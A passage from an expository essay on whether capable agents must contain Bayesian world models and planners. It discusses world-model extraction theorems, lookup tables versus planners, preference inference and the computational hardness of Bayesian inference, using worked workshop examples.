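The bounds so far require an agent to do fairly well at every goal. Nayebi requires a low *average* regret, written δ̄, over all transitions and thresholds, and also allows the agent to randomise. When the agent sees the full state, the average error in the recovered probabilities after N tries per transition is at most

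$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sqrt{\frac{1+2\gamma}{1-2\gamma}}+\bar\delta\,\frac{1+2\gamma}{4\gamma}$$

plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/N. We can choose any γ between 0 and ½ to make the bound as tight as possible. With an average regret of 0.02 and 250 tries, the first two terms come to about 0.13. Richens and colleagues' stricter condition gives 0.032 for a failure rate of 0.02 and the same number of tries.

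More tries can't bring Nayebi's bound below the average regret. An agent with low average regret may still bet badly at a small share of the thresholds, and if these are next to the point where it should switch, they shift the estimate. More tries don't correct this if the agent keeps getting the same share wrong.

For agents that can't see the full state, Nayebi considers bets about future observations. Even-money bets don't generally reveal an agent's probabilities, however well it bets. If a robot hears a test beep and bets that the machine will prove faulty, we learn only that the robot considers a fault more likely than not.

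Nayebi solves this by comparing each bet with lotteries of known probability. We let the robot choose between a prize if the machine proves faulty and the same prize with probability 0.05, then repeat the choice with probabilities 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 0.95. After a beep, the posterior probability of a fault is 0.69, so a perfect robot prefers the bet on the machine to the seven lotteries up to 0.65. It prefers the bet in 7 of the 10 choices, so our estimate is 0.7. After silence, the posterior is 0.027, so the robot always prefers the lottery and our estimate is 0. With K lotteries and an average regret of δ̄ on these choices, the mean squared error is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²).

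This is strong evidence for the informational reading of any agent that passes the test. Nayebi's method also qualifies the result about immediate goals. Each choice settles a single bet, but we can infer a probability from the choices together, because the lotteries provide the scale that Richens and colleagues get from repetition.

### Why counterfactuals stay hidden

Even a perfect agent's choices don't always reveal what would have happened if it had acted differently. Nayebi proves this with two environments, which we can picture as two machines that each have a left and a right lever. A robot pulls one of the levers, and whether the machine starts depends on a hidden coin toss. The first machine starts on heads, whichever lever the robot pulls. The second starts on heads if the robot pulls the left lever and on tails if it pulls the right one.

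Each lever starts each machine half the time, so a robot that knows all the transition probabilities can't tell the machines apart. Suppose it pulls the left lever and the machine starts. The coin must have landed heads, so the right lever would also have started the first machine but not the second. For every goal that concerns what the robot does and what happens next, the same policy is best on both machines, so however competent the robot is at these goals, its behaviour doesn't show which machine it believes it has.

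### Whether the agent uses the model

An observer may be able to compute a world model from a policy even if the agent itself never uses one. The robot could be following a short list like the workshop's two-line table, "red for k = 0 or 1, green for k = 2 or more". We could infer as much about the fault rate from this list as from a perfect calculator's bets. But the list contains no estimate of P, and the robot would have to convert it into one before using it to predict the next delivery. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model, for example to plan.

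The term "world model" makes it easy to draw a stronger conclusion. According to Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, researchers apply it to anything from learned simulators to models that generate observations and actions together, and even a policy can count as containing one implicitly. Richens and colleagues use a more specific definition, which requires a world model to approximate the transition probabilities. But the agent doesn't have to store them in any particular form, so the robot's list still encodes a world model under this definition.

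A list of answers is implausible if the agent must be competent at every goal. With only two states and two actions, there are 48 simple goals and 110,592 chains of three. Since a goal can offer a choice between any number of chains, a complete list would need about 2 to the power 110,592 entries, so an agent that could handle all these goals would have to compute its answers. But nobody could test an agent on so many goals, and the extraction procedures need far fewer. The number that Cifuentes's proof uses for each transition grows in proportion to n, so a list could cover those goals.

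The best-known case against internal models is Rodney Brooks's *Intelligence without representation* (1991), in which he proposed that the world is its own best model and that all intelligent behaviour can emerge from a loop of perception and action without explicit representations. Richens and colleagues reply that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, because any agent that meets their conditions has learned a world model, whether or not its designers intended it to. They take this as a reason to build explicit models.

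Their theorem is a good reply to anyone who hopes a general agent could avoid learning how its environment works. It is less effective against Brooks's claim about explicit representations, because the model it guarantees may be only implicit in the policy. The theorem also relies on making the agent commit itself before it can observe its environment. If the robot could order some machines before pressing a button, it could start without knowing the fault rate and learn it by observation, as Brooks suggests. It would still need an internal record of how many of those machines were faulty, though a simple count would do.

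### Goals that come from outside

Richens and colleagues compare their procedure with planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning means working out a policy from a known goal and world model, while inverse reinforcement learning means inferring the goal from a known policy and world model. Their procedure infers the world model from the policy and the goal, so it works only if we know what the agent is trying to achieve.

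Suppose that, unknown to us, the robot values a success with the green button twice as much as one with the red button. At k = 1, green is worth 2 × 0.376 = 0.752 and red is worth 0.624, so the robot switches at k = 1 instead of k = 2. We would estimate the fault rate at 0.1, although the robot knows that it is 0.2. A robot that mistakenly believed the rate was 0.1 would also switch at k = 1, and so might one that knew the rate and cared only about success but bet carelessly. The same ambiguity between beliefs and utilities affects the representation theorems.

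The theorem avoids the ambiguity by assuming that the agent comes close to the highest possible chance of achieving whatever goal we give it. Such an agent behaves roughly like an expected-utility maximiser that assigns a utility of 1 to success and 0 to failure. Because the theorem assumes this behaviour, it can't be evidence that capable agents maximise expected utility. It also doesn't explain why an agent would have a utility function of its own when nobody gives it a goal.

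The theorem also doesn't imply that the agent computes an argmax internally, because a robot with the right list presses the same buttons as one that compares the two chances of success.

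## Whether a Bayesian planner is the simplest explanation

A list of answers becomes enormous when there are many goals, so defenders of the algorithmic reading can argue that the simplest mechanism for capable behaviour is one that plans with beliefs and goals, and that capable agents therefore probably contain one. "Simplest" could mean that the planner is a short program, that it gives an observer a compact theory of the agent, or that it has few separable parts (beliefs, goals and a rule for choosing). Each claim needs its own evidence, and none is about storing the least information, which was the subject of the minimal map theorem.

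### Short programs and long tables

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions twenty times and gets one of two observations after each choice. Before its first choice there is one possible history of observations, before its second there are two, and before its twentieth there are 2^19. A lookup table needs a row for each history, or 1,048,575 rows in total, with one bit in each row to record the action. Each extra choice roughly doubles the table. A planner's program hardly grows, because going from twenty choices to forty changes only one number in it. A neural network with a billion 16-bit parameters would have room for the table for 33 choices but not for 34.

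In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, Harwood (2025) uses this difference to test whether a black box is a lookup table when the length of its program is known. He counts a program as a lookup table if it stores some representation of every input and output, even a compressed one. If all the inputs and outputs are different, a table for k inputs has 2k entries, which take at least 2k log₂(2k) bits. So 413 correct answers are enough to show that an 8,000-bit program isn't a table.

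But many programs are neither tables nor planners. One reader pointed out that almost all real programs mix calculation with lookup, and Harwood's bound excludes only pure tables. Suppose the workshop owner tests each machine twenty times and a replacement always costs 30. A table would need a row for each of about a million possible records, but the best policy is to replace the machine if at least eleven tests beep. A program that counts beeps is shorter than the table. It is also shorter than a planner because it contains no prior, error rates or costs. The planner becomes the shorter program only when these quantities vary.

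### The agent structure problem

Some researchers in agent foundations hope to prove that compact, capable programs must contain something like a planner. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth (2022) seeks a proof that if a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of outcomes, it very probably has an internal world model and a search process. Wentworth does not count proofs that a system merely behaves as if it had them, which excludes the standard coherence theorems and the good regulator theorem.

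*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) sketches what a theorem might look like. The agent structure consists of a world model that learns roughly as a Bayesian does, a planning module that proposes actions and predicts their outcomes, and a representation of values that selects among those outcomes. We run a large class of programs in many environments and discard those that perform badly or exceed a certain length. The length limit removes lookup tables. As we lengthen the runs, demand better performance and lower the length limit, the remaining programs should increasingly have this structure.

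If the limit on program length is too low, no capable program is short enough to meet it, so Altair keeps the limit at or above the length of some program that is an agent. The environments also have to be varied, because if they were all mazes without loops, a program could get out every time by keeping to the left-hand wall, without planning.

Altair would like a formula that takes a machine-learning model's number of parameters, running time and performance, and gives the minimum amount of agent structure the model must have. He hasn't yet defined "amount of agent structure", so he says his statement is not yet even a conjecture. He also allows that some programs might perform perfectly in the limit without any agent structure. His length limit doesn't exclude them, because it admits every program shorter than an agent. A proof would have to show that nothing like the beep counter can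 succeed across all the environments.

*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* proves a much weaker result about policies that are finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states that read their input one symbol at a time. The environment and the set of goals keep growing, so a lookup table eventually has no entry for most of the goals it encounters, and it takes a default action for those. A policy whose total success grows faster than that of every policy that always takes the same action can't be a table. It must respond to infinitely many inputs with one action and to infinitely many others with another, so its automaton must contain at least two distinct loops. The post's author concedes that this is a long way from agent structure. A relay that acts on the most recent test already has two such loops, one for repeated beeps and one for repeated silences.

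In *Agent foundations*, Altair explains that he looks for theorems instead of running experiments because he thinks that researchers already have enough information about agents and that existing AI models don't display the phenomenon he wants to understand. One reader objected that it is an empirical question how far people and AI models are well described as agents. The reader is right, because we could apply even a proven theorem to a brain or a network only after checking that it met the theorem's conditions.

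### Whether running time counts

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, is an extreme case of a planner with a short description. Demski and Garrabrant give its action at step k as

$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that might be generating the agent's environment, ℓ(q) is its length in bits, and U is a universal computer that runs it. The last sum covers every program that would respond to the agent's actions with exactly these observations o and rewards r. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth. Programs that contradict the agent's past observations drop out, which is how AIXI learns. The square bracket adds up the rewards from now until the last step, m. The remaining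 sums add up these weighted rewards across everything the agent might observe, and the maximums choose its best action at each step.

This one line contains a prior, a way of updating it, expected utility and an argmax. Although this definition of AIXI is short, it isn't a short program, because no computer can evaluate it. There are infinitely many programs to consider and no general method for telling which of them will ever produce an output.

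Even a computable planner may take too long to be useful. In the task with twenty choices, a planner that tries every sequence of actions and observations has to go through 4^20 of them, about 1.1 trillion. The table is long, but finding a row in it takes only a few steps. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, discuss two measures of complexity that include running time. One adds the logarithm of the time to the program's length, and the other adds the time itself. If the planner's program is 8,000 bits long and each sequence takes one step, the scores are roughly these:

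| Measure | Planner | Table |
|---|---|---|
| length | 8,000 | 1.05 million |
| length plus log₂ of time | 8,040 | 1.05 million |
| length plus time | 1.1 trillion | 1.05 million |

The planner is simpler on the first two measures and far more complex on the last. It could avoid most of the running time by treating histories with the same posterior alike, although exact inference can still be very slow. Which measure matters depends on how the agent came about, because simplicity is evidence about a mechanism only if evolution, training or a designer favoured mechanisms that are simple by that measure.

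Speed can also favour a planner. A commenter on Wentworth's post imagined a computer that sends out robots each day and bases the next day's robots on those that did best. It is hard to say where this system keeps a world model. To speed it up, we could train a predictor of how well a robot with a given policy would do, then search for policies predicted to do well. The improved system clearly has a world model and a search process, which reduce the number of robots it has to try. But the commenter suspected that this is only one of several ways to organise information for action.

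### Economical theories of behaviour

We can also judge the planner as a theory of an agent without claiming anything about the agent's program. We take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the *intentional stance* when we interpret a thing's behaviour as if the thing were a rational agent that chooses based on its beliefs and desires. We take the *physical stance* when we predict its behaviour from the laws of physics and what it is made of.

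Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare these stances using three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain a falling stone more simply than a desire to reach the ground, because the desire would not explain why the stone follows a parabola. For a thermostat, "heat when it is colder than the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. For the third example, a game-playing computer, they use the policy network of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which chooses strong moves even without the program's tree search. The network's mechanical description is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

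The short theory of the Go network refers to a goal whether or not anything inside the network represents one, so it is evidence for the behavioural reading but not for the algorithmic one. It is also easier to state than to use, because predicting the next move requires working out which moves win.

### Many ways to divide behaviour into goals and planning

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the intended combination of goals and planning isn't the only simple one, even as a theory of behaviour. They imagine an observer who knows a person's policy, π (what she would do in every situation), and wants to infer her goals. They describe the person by a *reward function*, R, which gives a number to each action in each state, and a *planner*, p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all her rationality, biases and mistakes. The pair fits if p(R) = π.

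Any reward function can fit any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and returns π. These five pairs all fit an owner who replaces the machine after a beep and runs it after silence:

| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| low bills are good | takes the action with the highest expected reward |
| high bills are good | takes the action with the lowest expected reward |
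| everything is worth 0 | ignores rewards and follows the policy |
| 1 for following the policy, 0 otherwise | takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for following the policy, 0 otherwise | takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

An observer can't identify which of these pairs is right by looking for the shortest program. Applying a pair's planner to its reward function gives the policy, and in any reasonable programming language this takes only a short instruction, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The last three pairs consist of the policy plus a short instruction, so they are about as simple as any pair can be. Since the second pair differs from the first by only two minus signs, we can't use program length to determine whether the owner competently avoids large bills or wants them and always makes the worst choice. Counting running time doesn't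 solve the problem either, because a planner that ignores rewards takes no longer to run than the policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that for real people, the pair we would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to specify how much of each price was bias, which the policy alone doesn't determine. People also disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds about it. These are good reasons to expect extra complexity, but they don't prove it.

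The argument doesn't refute the claim that the shortest program for a capable agent's policy is a planner. Suppose an owner faces so many combinations of tests and prices that the shortest program for her policy uses Bayes' rule and compares expected costs. The pair that "ignores rewards and follows the policy" still contains this program, because it includes the policy. But we can't determine from program length whether she wants to avoid what the program counts as costs.

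### Adding assumptions about the agent

People often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational. People can't learn these assumptions from observation alone. One is that people choose the best action apart from random mistakes. This rules out the owner who always makes the worst choice, but it leads to wrong inferences about people's goals when their mistakes are systematic.

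Looking inside the agent may help too. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and has to call or fold. She may want to win his money or to flatter him by letting him win. Her cards are strong, but he is betting very confidently. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both call on this hand, but the first program plays for money and the second plays to lose. To tell them apart, we have to know that the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents it.

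Orseau and colleagues avoid the degenerate pairs by restricting the planner. In their method, an *agent* chooses the best action for some goal, apart from random errors, while a *device* follows a direct rule from inputs to outputs. They give the two descriptions equal prior probabilities and apply Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

Here M_g is the average probability of the observed actions across all agents, weighted by their priors, and M_d is the same average for devices.

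They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent description assumed that the triangle's goal was to reach one of the balloons. The device description assumed that it responded only to its last move and the cell in front of it, which still allowed about 10^14 deterministic devices. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent description was about 940 times as probable as the device description. When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, the ratio was nearly 100,000, because the route was hard for a device to produce. When the triangle ran in circles, the device description was more probable.

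In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The method favoured the agent description over the device description only when the researchers allowed agents to change goals. It gave a triangle that moved at random a 0.92 probability of being a device, although neither description fitted well. The method has to divide all the probability between the two sets of descriptions, so its answer depends on which descriptions the researchers include.

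The result also depends on how the comparison penalises computation. If the devices include every computable program, some of them can run planners, so describing an agent as a device takes only a fixed number of extra bits. Penalising devices for running time reduces this advantage, but then almost everything may look like an agent, because the planning in agent descriptions isn't penalised. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the penalty for the length of an agent's goal. This may be reasonable, but it is another assumption that the agent's behaviour can't justify.

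### Separating beliefs, goals and choice

The case for separate parts is that an agent can reuse them. If there are ten possible beliefs and ten possible goals, an agent with separate parts stores twenty items and one rule for combining them, while a table needs a hundred responses, one for each pair of belief and goal. Wentworth makes separation part of his definition of a search process. The process accepts any of a broad range of goals, returns a plan, and otherwise exchanges only noise with the rest of the system. His world model is also separate. It takes in observations and responds to queries from the search process.

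A commenter on his post described an agent without this division. It samples some world models, scores each by how well it fits the evidence, adjusts its plan slightly in proportion to the scores, and repeats. The commenter argued that it would eventually reach the same plan as an agent that first worked out its beliefs, without ever storing its overall beliefs. Another reader asked whether finding good world models still requires a separate modelling step. It does, so modelling and planning remain different operations, but the agent stores no overall belief that we could take out and use with another goal. The commenter accepted that the method generally needs more computation. It would be worth knowing whether the fastest agents must separate the two.

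Learning can also combine beliefs and goals into a single number. A controller could learn from past bills that running an untested machine costs 20 on average, without storing the probability of a fault or its cost. If the cost of a fault then rose to 200, this controller would fail the transfer test, because it would need new bills to raise its estimate to 40.

Large language models use the same weights for what they know and how they choose. Those weights can still compute separate quantities, so we have to examine the models' internal states rather than treat shared weights as evidence against separation, as some people do. Suppose we train a network to manage the workshop with ten tests per machine and many different prices, but never show it five beeps together with a price of 15. We then copy its internal state for five beeps from one run and for a price of 15 from another, and put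 both into a third run. Five beeps out of ten give a fault probability of 0.2, so running the machine would cost 20 on average, which is more than the price of 15. If the network keeps beliefs and costs separate, it should replace the machine.

The agent should also succeed with many other new combinations, since it could get one right by luck. Changing the price of replacements should not change its estimate of the probability of a fault. If it considers faults less likely whenever replacements become more expensive, its beliefs depend on its goals.

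A network could pass these tests without an argmax by learning to replace the machine whenever the probability of a fault exceeds one-hundredth of the price. We could test for a separate choice rule by adding a third option, such as a cheap repair that works half the time. A network that scores every option and picks the best would need only the repair's cost and success rate to choose correctly, but one that relies on the threshold would have to learn a new rule.

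## Limits on Bayesian belief in a finite agent

A finite agent can't always work out its beliefs exactly, even if it keeps them separate from its goals. It may run out of time to compute the sums in Bayes' rule, or the truth may not be among the hypotheses it is comparing.

### The cost of updating

The denominator of Bayes' rule sums probabilities over every possible state. So far the workshop's machine has had two states, faulty and sound. If we instead describe it by thirty parts that can each work or fail, it has 2^30 states (about 1.07 billion), and every extra part doubles the number.

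Causal structure shortens the description. A *Bayesian network* is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences, and a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' values. If no part depends directly on more than two others, thirty tables of at most four numbers each determine the probability of each of the 1.07 billion states.

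Structure can also shorten the calculation. Suppose the parts form a chain in which each affects only the next. We can use the first part's probability of failure to work out the second's, then use the second's to work out the third's, and so on. Each step takes four multiplications, so reaching the thirtieth part takes 116. This is a simple case of *message passing*. *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (2012) notes that message passing solves any tree-shaped network in time proportional to its size.

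Other networks have no such shortcut. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is *NP-hard*. A method that solved every case quickly would also quickly solve a large family of problems for which most computer scientists believe no fast general method exists. Kwisthout's *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* shows the connection by turning logical formulas into networks. If three switches are each on with probability one half, and a lamp lights only when all three are off, then one of the eight combinations lights the lamp and its probability of lighting is 1/8. With a hundred switches and a complicated rule, the lamp's probability of lighting is above zero only if some combination satisfies the rule. Checking whether one does is a standard NP-hard problem.

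Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that once an agent has made an observation, even estimating a probability to within any fixed error below one half is NP-hard. Before any observation, approximation is easy, because 10,000 random trials will almost always estimate the lamp's probability to within 0.02, however many switches there are.

We can see why by adding a coin and a second lamp. If the coin lands heads, the second lamp lights when the switches satisfy the rule. If it lands tails, the second lamp lights only when six further coins all land heads, a probability of 1/64. If we see the second lamp light, the probability that the first coin landed heads is (1/8)/(1/8 + 1/64), or 0.89, with the three-switch rule, and 0 with a rule that no combination satisfies. Even a very rough estimate of this probability is therefore enough to tell whether the rule has a solution. Random trials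 no longer help, because we have to discard every trial in which the second lamp stays dark. With fifty switches, a hundred further coins and a rule that has one solution, we would keep about one trial in two quadrillion.

Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, describes an exception that Dagum and Luby found in 1997. For each value of each variable, we divide its highest probability across all settings of its direct causes by its lowest. If these ratios are all modest, a randomised algorithm can estimate the answer quickly. In the workshop, a beep has probability 0.9 or 0.1, a ratio of 9. In the lamp network the probabilities are 1 and 0, so there is no finite ratio. Huggins concludes that inference is hard because of determinism. However, Kwisthout points out that the guarantee also requires a limit on how many variables the agent has observed, and an agent that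 can see observes a great many.

Cognitive scientists have often said that the brain copes with intractable Bayesian inference by approximating it. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, object that this is mathematically unfounded. For example, finding the most probable explanation of some observations is NP-hard, and so is finding any explanation whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold, however low. They accept that approximate algorithms often run fast and do well, but say this is because modellers try them on an easy class of problems. They argue that modellers should specify this class, because it explains the success. That may be difficult. *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (2025) describes an algorithm that is fast on a clearly defined class of problems, but nobody can tell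 in advance how much computation a given problem will need.

The hardness results apply to the answers an agent gives, whatever happens inside it. An agent that quickly gave the Bayesian answer on every network would be solving NP-hard problems quickly. If those problems have no fast solution, no fast agent can do this, and even the behavioural reading fails as a claim about all networks. The informational reading is easier to satisfy, because a record of the observations determines the posterior even if nobody has time to compute it. The hardness results describe the worst case, though, and an agent that meets only chains and trees can be exactly Bayesian. They rule out a finite agent that is Bayesian about everything, but leave open how Bayesian an agent is about the problems it meets.

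### World models written as programs

Some defenders of the standard account, including Wentworth and Lorell, replace the list of every possible world with a compact causal model. They start with a causal diagram, whose size is proportional to the size of the world it describes, not to the number of states that world could be in.

A diagram of the whole world would still be too large for an agent inside it, so Wentworth and Lorell write the model as a program made of small submodels that call one another. To model a workshop with a thousand identical machines, the agent needs only one submodel of a machine, which it reuses. A submodel can also call itself, so a few lines can describe an endless chain of causes. An agent can therefore represent a world far larger than its memory, as long as the world has enough repeated structure.

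Updating is local. A new observation changes the variables next to it, which send messages to their neighbours, and the messages stop where they make no difference. Seeing a bird fly past the window gives an office worker no information about the price of petrol, so no message has to pass between those two parts of the model. Wentworth and Lorell concede that nobody knows exactly what an algorithm for this kind of updating looks like for large, complex models.

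*Latent variables*, which the agent infers but never observes, reduce the work further. A child who asks why things with bark also have roots may be told that they are trees. "Tree" connects bark, roots and leaves, so the agent needn't store a separate link between every pair. Two agents can make the same predictions with different latent variables, and some latent variables, such as spirits, may correspond to nothing in the world. Latent variables also matter for goals, because someone who wants her husband to be happy cares about his happiness itself, not only how happy he looks to her.

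The agent needn't calculate any action's full expected utility either. To choose between actions a and b, it needs only the difference,

$$\sum_s P(s\mid o)\,\bigl[u(a,s)-u(b,s)\bigr]$$

for actions that don't change the state. Anything the agent values equally under both actions drops out, so it can order lunch without considering most of what it cares about. When actions do change the state, it has to follow their consequences only as far as they differ.

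Finally, the agent stores earlier results. Suppose the workshop's owner once worked out that testing a machine saves her 10.2 on average and now relies on that figure. If the price of a replacement rises to 80, her best choice no longer depends on the test result, but she will overpay for tests until she recalculates. Wentworth and Lorell use such stored values to explain why otherwise Bayesian people have inconsistent values and beliefs. The agent can detect some inconsistencies by checking a stored value against neighbouring ones, but removing them may take a lot of thought.

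This picture removes the need for a full list of worlds, but the hardness results still apply. Cooper's proof is already about causal diagrams, and a language of programs that can express all those diagrams makes the general problem no easier. Giving each variable few neighbours isn't enough to make inference fast either. *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* studies random networks and finds that the property that makes inference fast, roughly a resemblance to a tree, disappears while the networks are still sparse. In a network with loops, a message can also return to its source and be treated as new evidence.

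The real world isn't a random network, and Wentworth and Lorell may be right that most messages die out quickly. Someone would have to check this claim against the world and the agents in it. If it is true, the algorithmic reading is possible for everyday beliefs, but only in a modified form, because an agent that relies on out-of-date results doesn't always choose the action with the highest expected utility.

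### Learning to answer directly

*Amortised inference* is a rival description of how an agent might get its beliefs. The agent learns a direct route from observations to answers, so it spreads the cost of learning over all its later uses. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, do this for Bayesian networks by investing computation in advance to answer many later queries quickly. A causal model runs from causes to observations, and their algorithms learn a version that runs the other way. With one machine and one test, both versions describe the same joint probabilities:

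$$P(\text{fault})\,P(\text{beep}\mid\text{fault})=P(\text{beep})\,P(\text{fault}\mid\text{beep})$$

The left side is 0.2 × 0.9 and the right side is 0.26 × 0.69. An agent that has learned the right side can get the posterior without dividing. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, applied the idea to human reasoning.

In Wentworth and Lorell's picture, a stored value is the result of a calculation that the agent could repeat. An amortised agent may never have done the calculation. It could have learned from thousands of past machines that about 69 per cent of those that beeped were faulty. If someone told it that half of all new machines are faulty, an agent with a causal model would change only its prior, and its posterior after a beep would rise to 0.9. The amortised agent would stay at 0.69 until it had seen enough new machines, unless its training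 had also included many different fault rates.

Amortised answers are also least reliable where the agent has least practice. If the workshop tests each machine ten times, about 1.5 machines in a thousand produce exactly five beeps, so after 2,000 machines the agent has seen about three such cases. The correct probability of a fault in each case is 0.2, so there is a roughly even chance that none of the three was faulty. An agent that relied only on those three would then conclude that five beeps rule out a fault. A better learner would generalise from other counts, but the hardness results apply to every method of learning, so a small, fast amortised agent must also make mistakes somewhere.

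Amortisation conflicts with the algorithmic reading for beliefs, at least at the moment of decision, but it fits the informational reading, since the agent's state may still carry an accurate posterior. Real agents may combine amortisation with explicit inference by using a learned guess as the starting point, much as a chess player may judge a position at a glance and then calculate a few moves ahead.

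Even the ideal answer changes when updating is expensive. The textbook chapter *The Bayesian brain* considers an agent that wants accurate beliefs but pays a cost that rises with the distance between its old beliefs and its new ones. The best beliefs for this agent are

$$q(s\mid o)\propto P(o\mid s)^{1/(1+\lambda)}\,P(s)$$

where λ is the price of updating. At λ = 0 this is Bayes' rule. At λ = 1 the agent takes the square root of each likelihood, so a beep multiplies the odds of a fault by 3 instead of 9, and the owner's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.43 instead of 0.69. If a replacement costs 50, she should replace the machine by Bayes' rule but will run it.

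The derivation assumes nothing about the algorithm, so the formula supports only a modified behavioural reading. Whether such an agent counts as approximately Bayesian depends partly on how we define the term, and Levy denies that the mind is approximately Bayesian on any reasonable understanding of approximation. The description tells us something if we say how large the errors are and on which tasks they occur, but defenders of the account often leave this out.

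### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

Even with unlimited computation, Bayes' rule would only compare the hypotheses an agent already has. *Realisability* is the assumption that one of them is true, and Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent inside its environment can't rely on this assumption. The environment contains the agent, so a complete model of the environment would have to include a complete model of the agent, which would be as large as the agent itself.

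Bayesian updating can go wrong, for example, when an agent watches a fair coin but allows only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads with probability 0.3 or 0.7. The agent initially considers them equally likely. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.7 by 7/3 and each tail divides them by 7/3, so after H heads and T tails the odds are (7/3)^(H − T).

| Heads in 100 tosses | Odds in favour of 0.7 | Probability the agent gives to heads next |
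|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 52 | 30 to 1 | 0.69 |
| 55 | 4,800 to 1 | 0.70 |
| 60 | 23 million to 1 | 0.70 |

A fair coin gives a result at least as uneven as 60 to 40 in about one in eighteen runs of 100 tosses. The agent is then almost certain of a false hypothesis, and more data won't fix this. The gap between heads and tails keeps fluctuating, by larger and larger amounts, so the agent will repeatedly grow more certain and then change its mind, without ever settling. If the coin instead landed heads with probability 0.55, the agent would settle permanently on 0.7, which is false but is the closer of its two hypotheses.

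A person who saw 500 heads in 1,000 tosses would reject both hypotheses, since each makes such a result extremely improbable. Bayes' rule can't reject both, because it uses only the ratio of the probabilities they give the result. At exactly 500 heads that ratio is 1, and the agent correctly gives the next head a probability of one half. If the next toss is heads, the agent raises the probability of heads on the following toss to 0.58.

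Demski and Garrabrant explain what a Bayesian can still guarantee. Treat each hypothesis h as an expert whose advice the agent trusts in proportion to its prior, π(h). The agent gives any sequence of observations e a probability of at least π(h)h(e), where h(e) is the probability that the expert gives it. If we measure a forecaster's loss by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, then

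$$-\log_2 P(e)\;\le\;-\log_2 h(e)+\log_2\frac{1}{\pi(h)}$$

If the agent trusts two experts equally at the start, its total loss is never more than one bit above that of the better expert, even after a million tosses. But if the coin is fair, both experts predict poorly, and in the long run the agent loses about 0.13 bits per toss more than someone who knows the coin is fair. The guarantee therefore limits the agent's loss only relative to the hypotheses it has.

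The guarantee also covers only predictions, not actions. The known proofs that AIXI acts well further require realisability. A misspecified agent can choose badly even when its hypotheses look sensible. Suppose the workshop's second test shares its wiring with the first and always repeats its result. An owner who assumes that the two tests err independently will conclude after two beeps that the probability of a fault is 0.95, when it is still 0.69. If a replacement costs 80, she will buy one, although running the machine would have cost 69 on average.

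Adding hypotheses solves both problems. An owner who gives even a small prior probability to shared wiring will discover it once she has seen enough pairs of results, and an agent that considers every bias from 0 to 1 will soon learn that the coin is fair. An agent rarely needs an exact model of the whole world, so a rough model of the part that matters may be good enough.

A Bayesian agent therefore need not end up with true beliefs, because its list of hypotheses may leave out the true one. This doesn't refute any of the three readings, since an agent that applies Bayes' rule to a bad list of hypotheses is still applying Bayes' rule. But it weakens the reason to expect successful agents to be Bayesian. The standard account also doesn't describe how an agent notices that all its hypotheses are failing and invents a new one.

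### Uncertainty about mathematics

Demski and Garrabrant point out that a small agent might know the true laws of physics and the world's starting conditions and still be unable to work out most of what they imply. A Bayesian, however, is supposed to know everything its beliefs imply.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) show how demanding this is in *Logical Induction*. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Every statement implies every mathematical truth, so if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, and a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Anyone who hasn't calculated the digit should give 7 a probability of about 0.1, and can improve on that estimate just by thinking more, without observing the outside world.

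An agent still has the problem if it starts with imperfect probabilities for mathematical statements and conditions on each theorem it proves. Demski and Garrabrant explain that no computable set of probabilities is consistent with a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. Every hypothesis such an agent could have is therefore wrong, and its beliefs can swing back and forth like the coin-watcher's.

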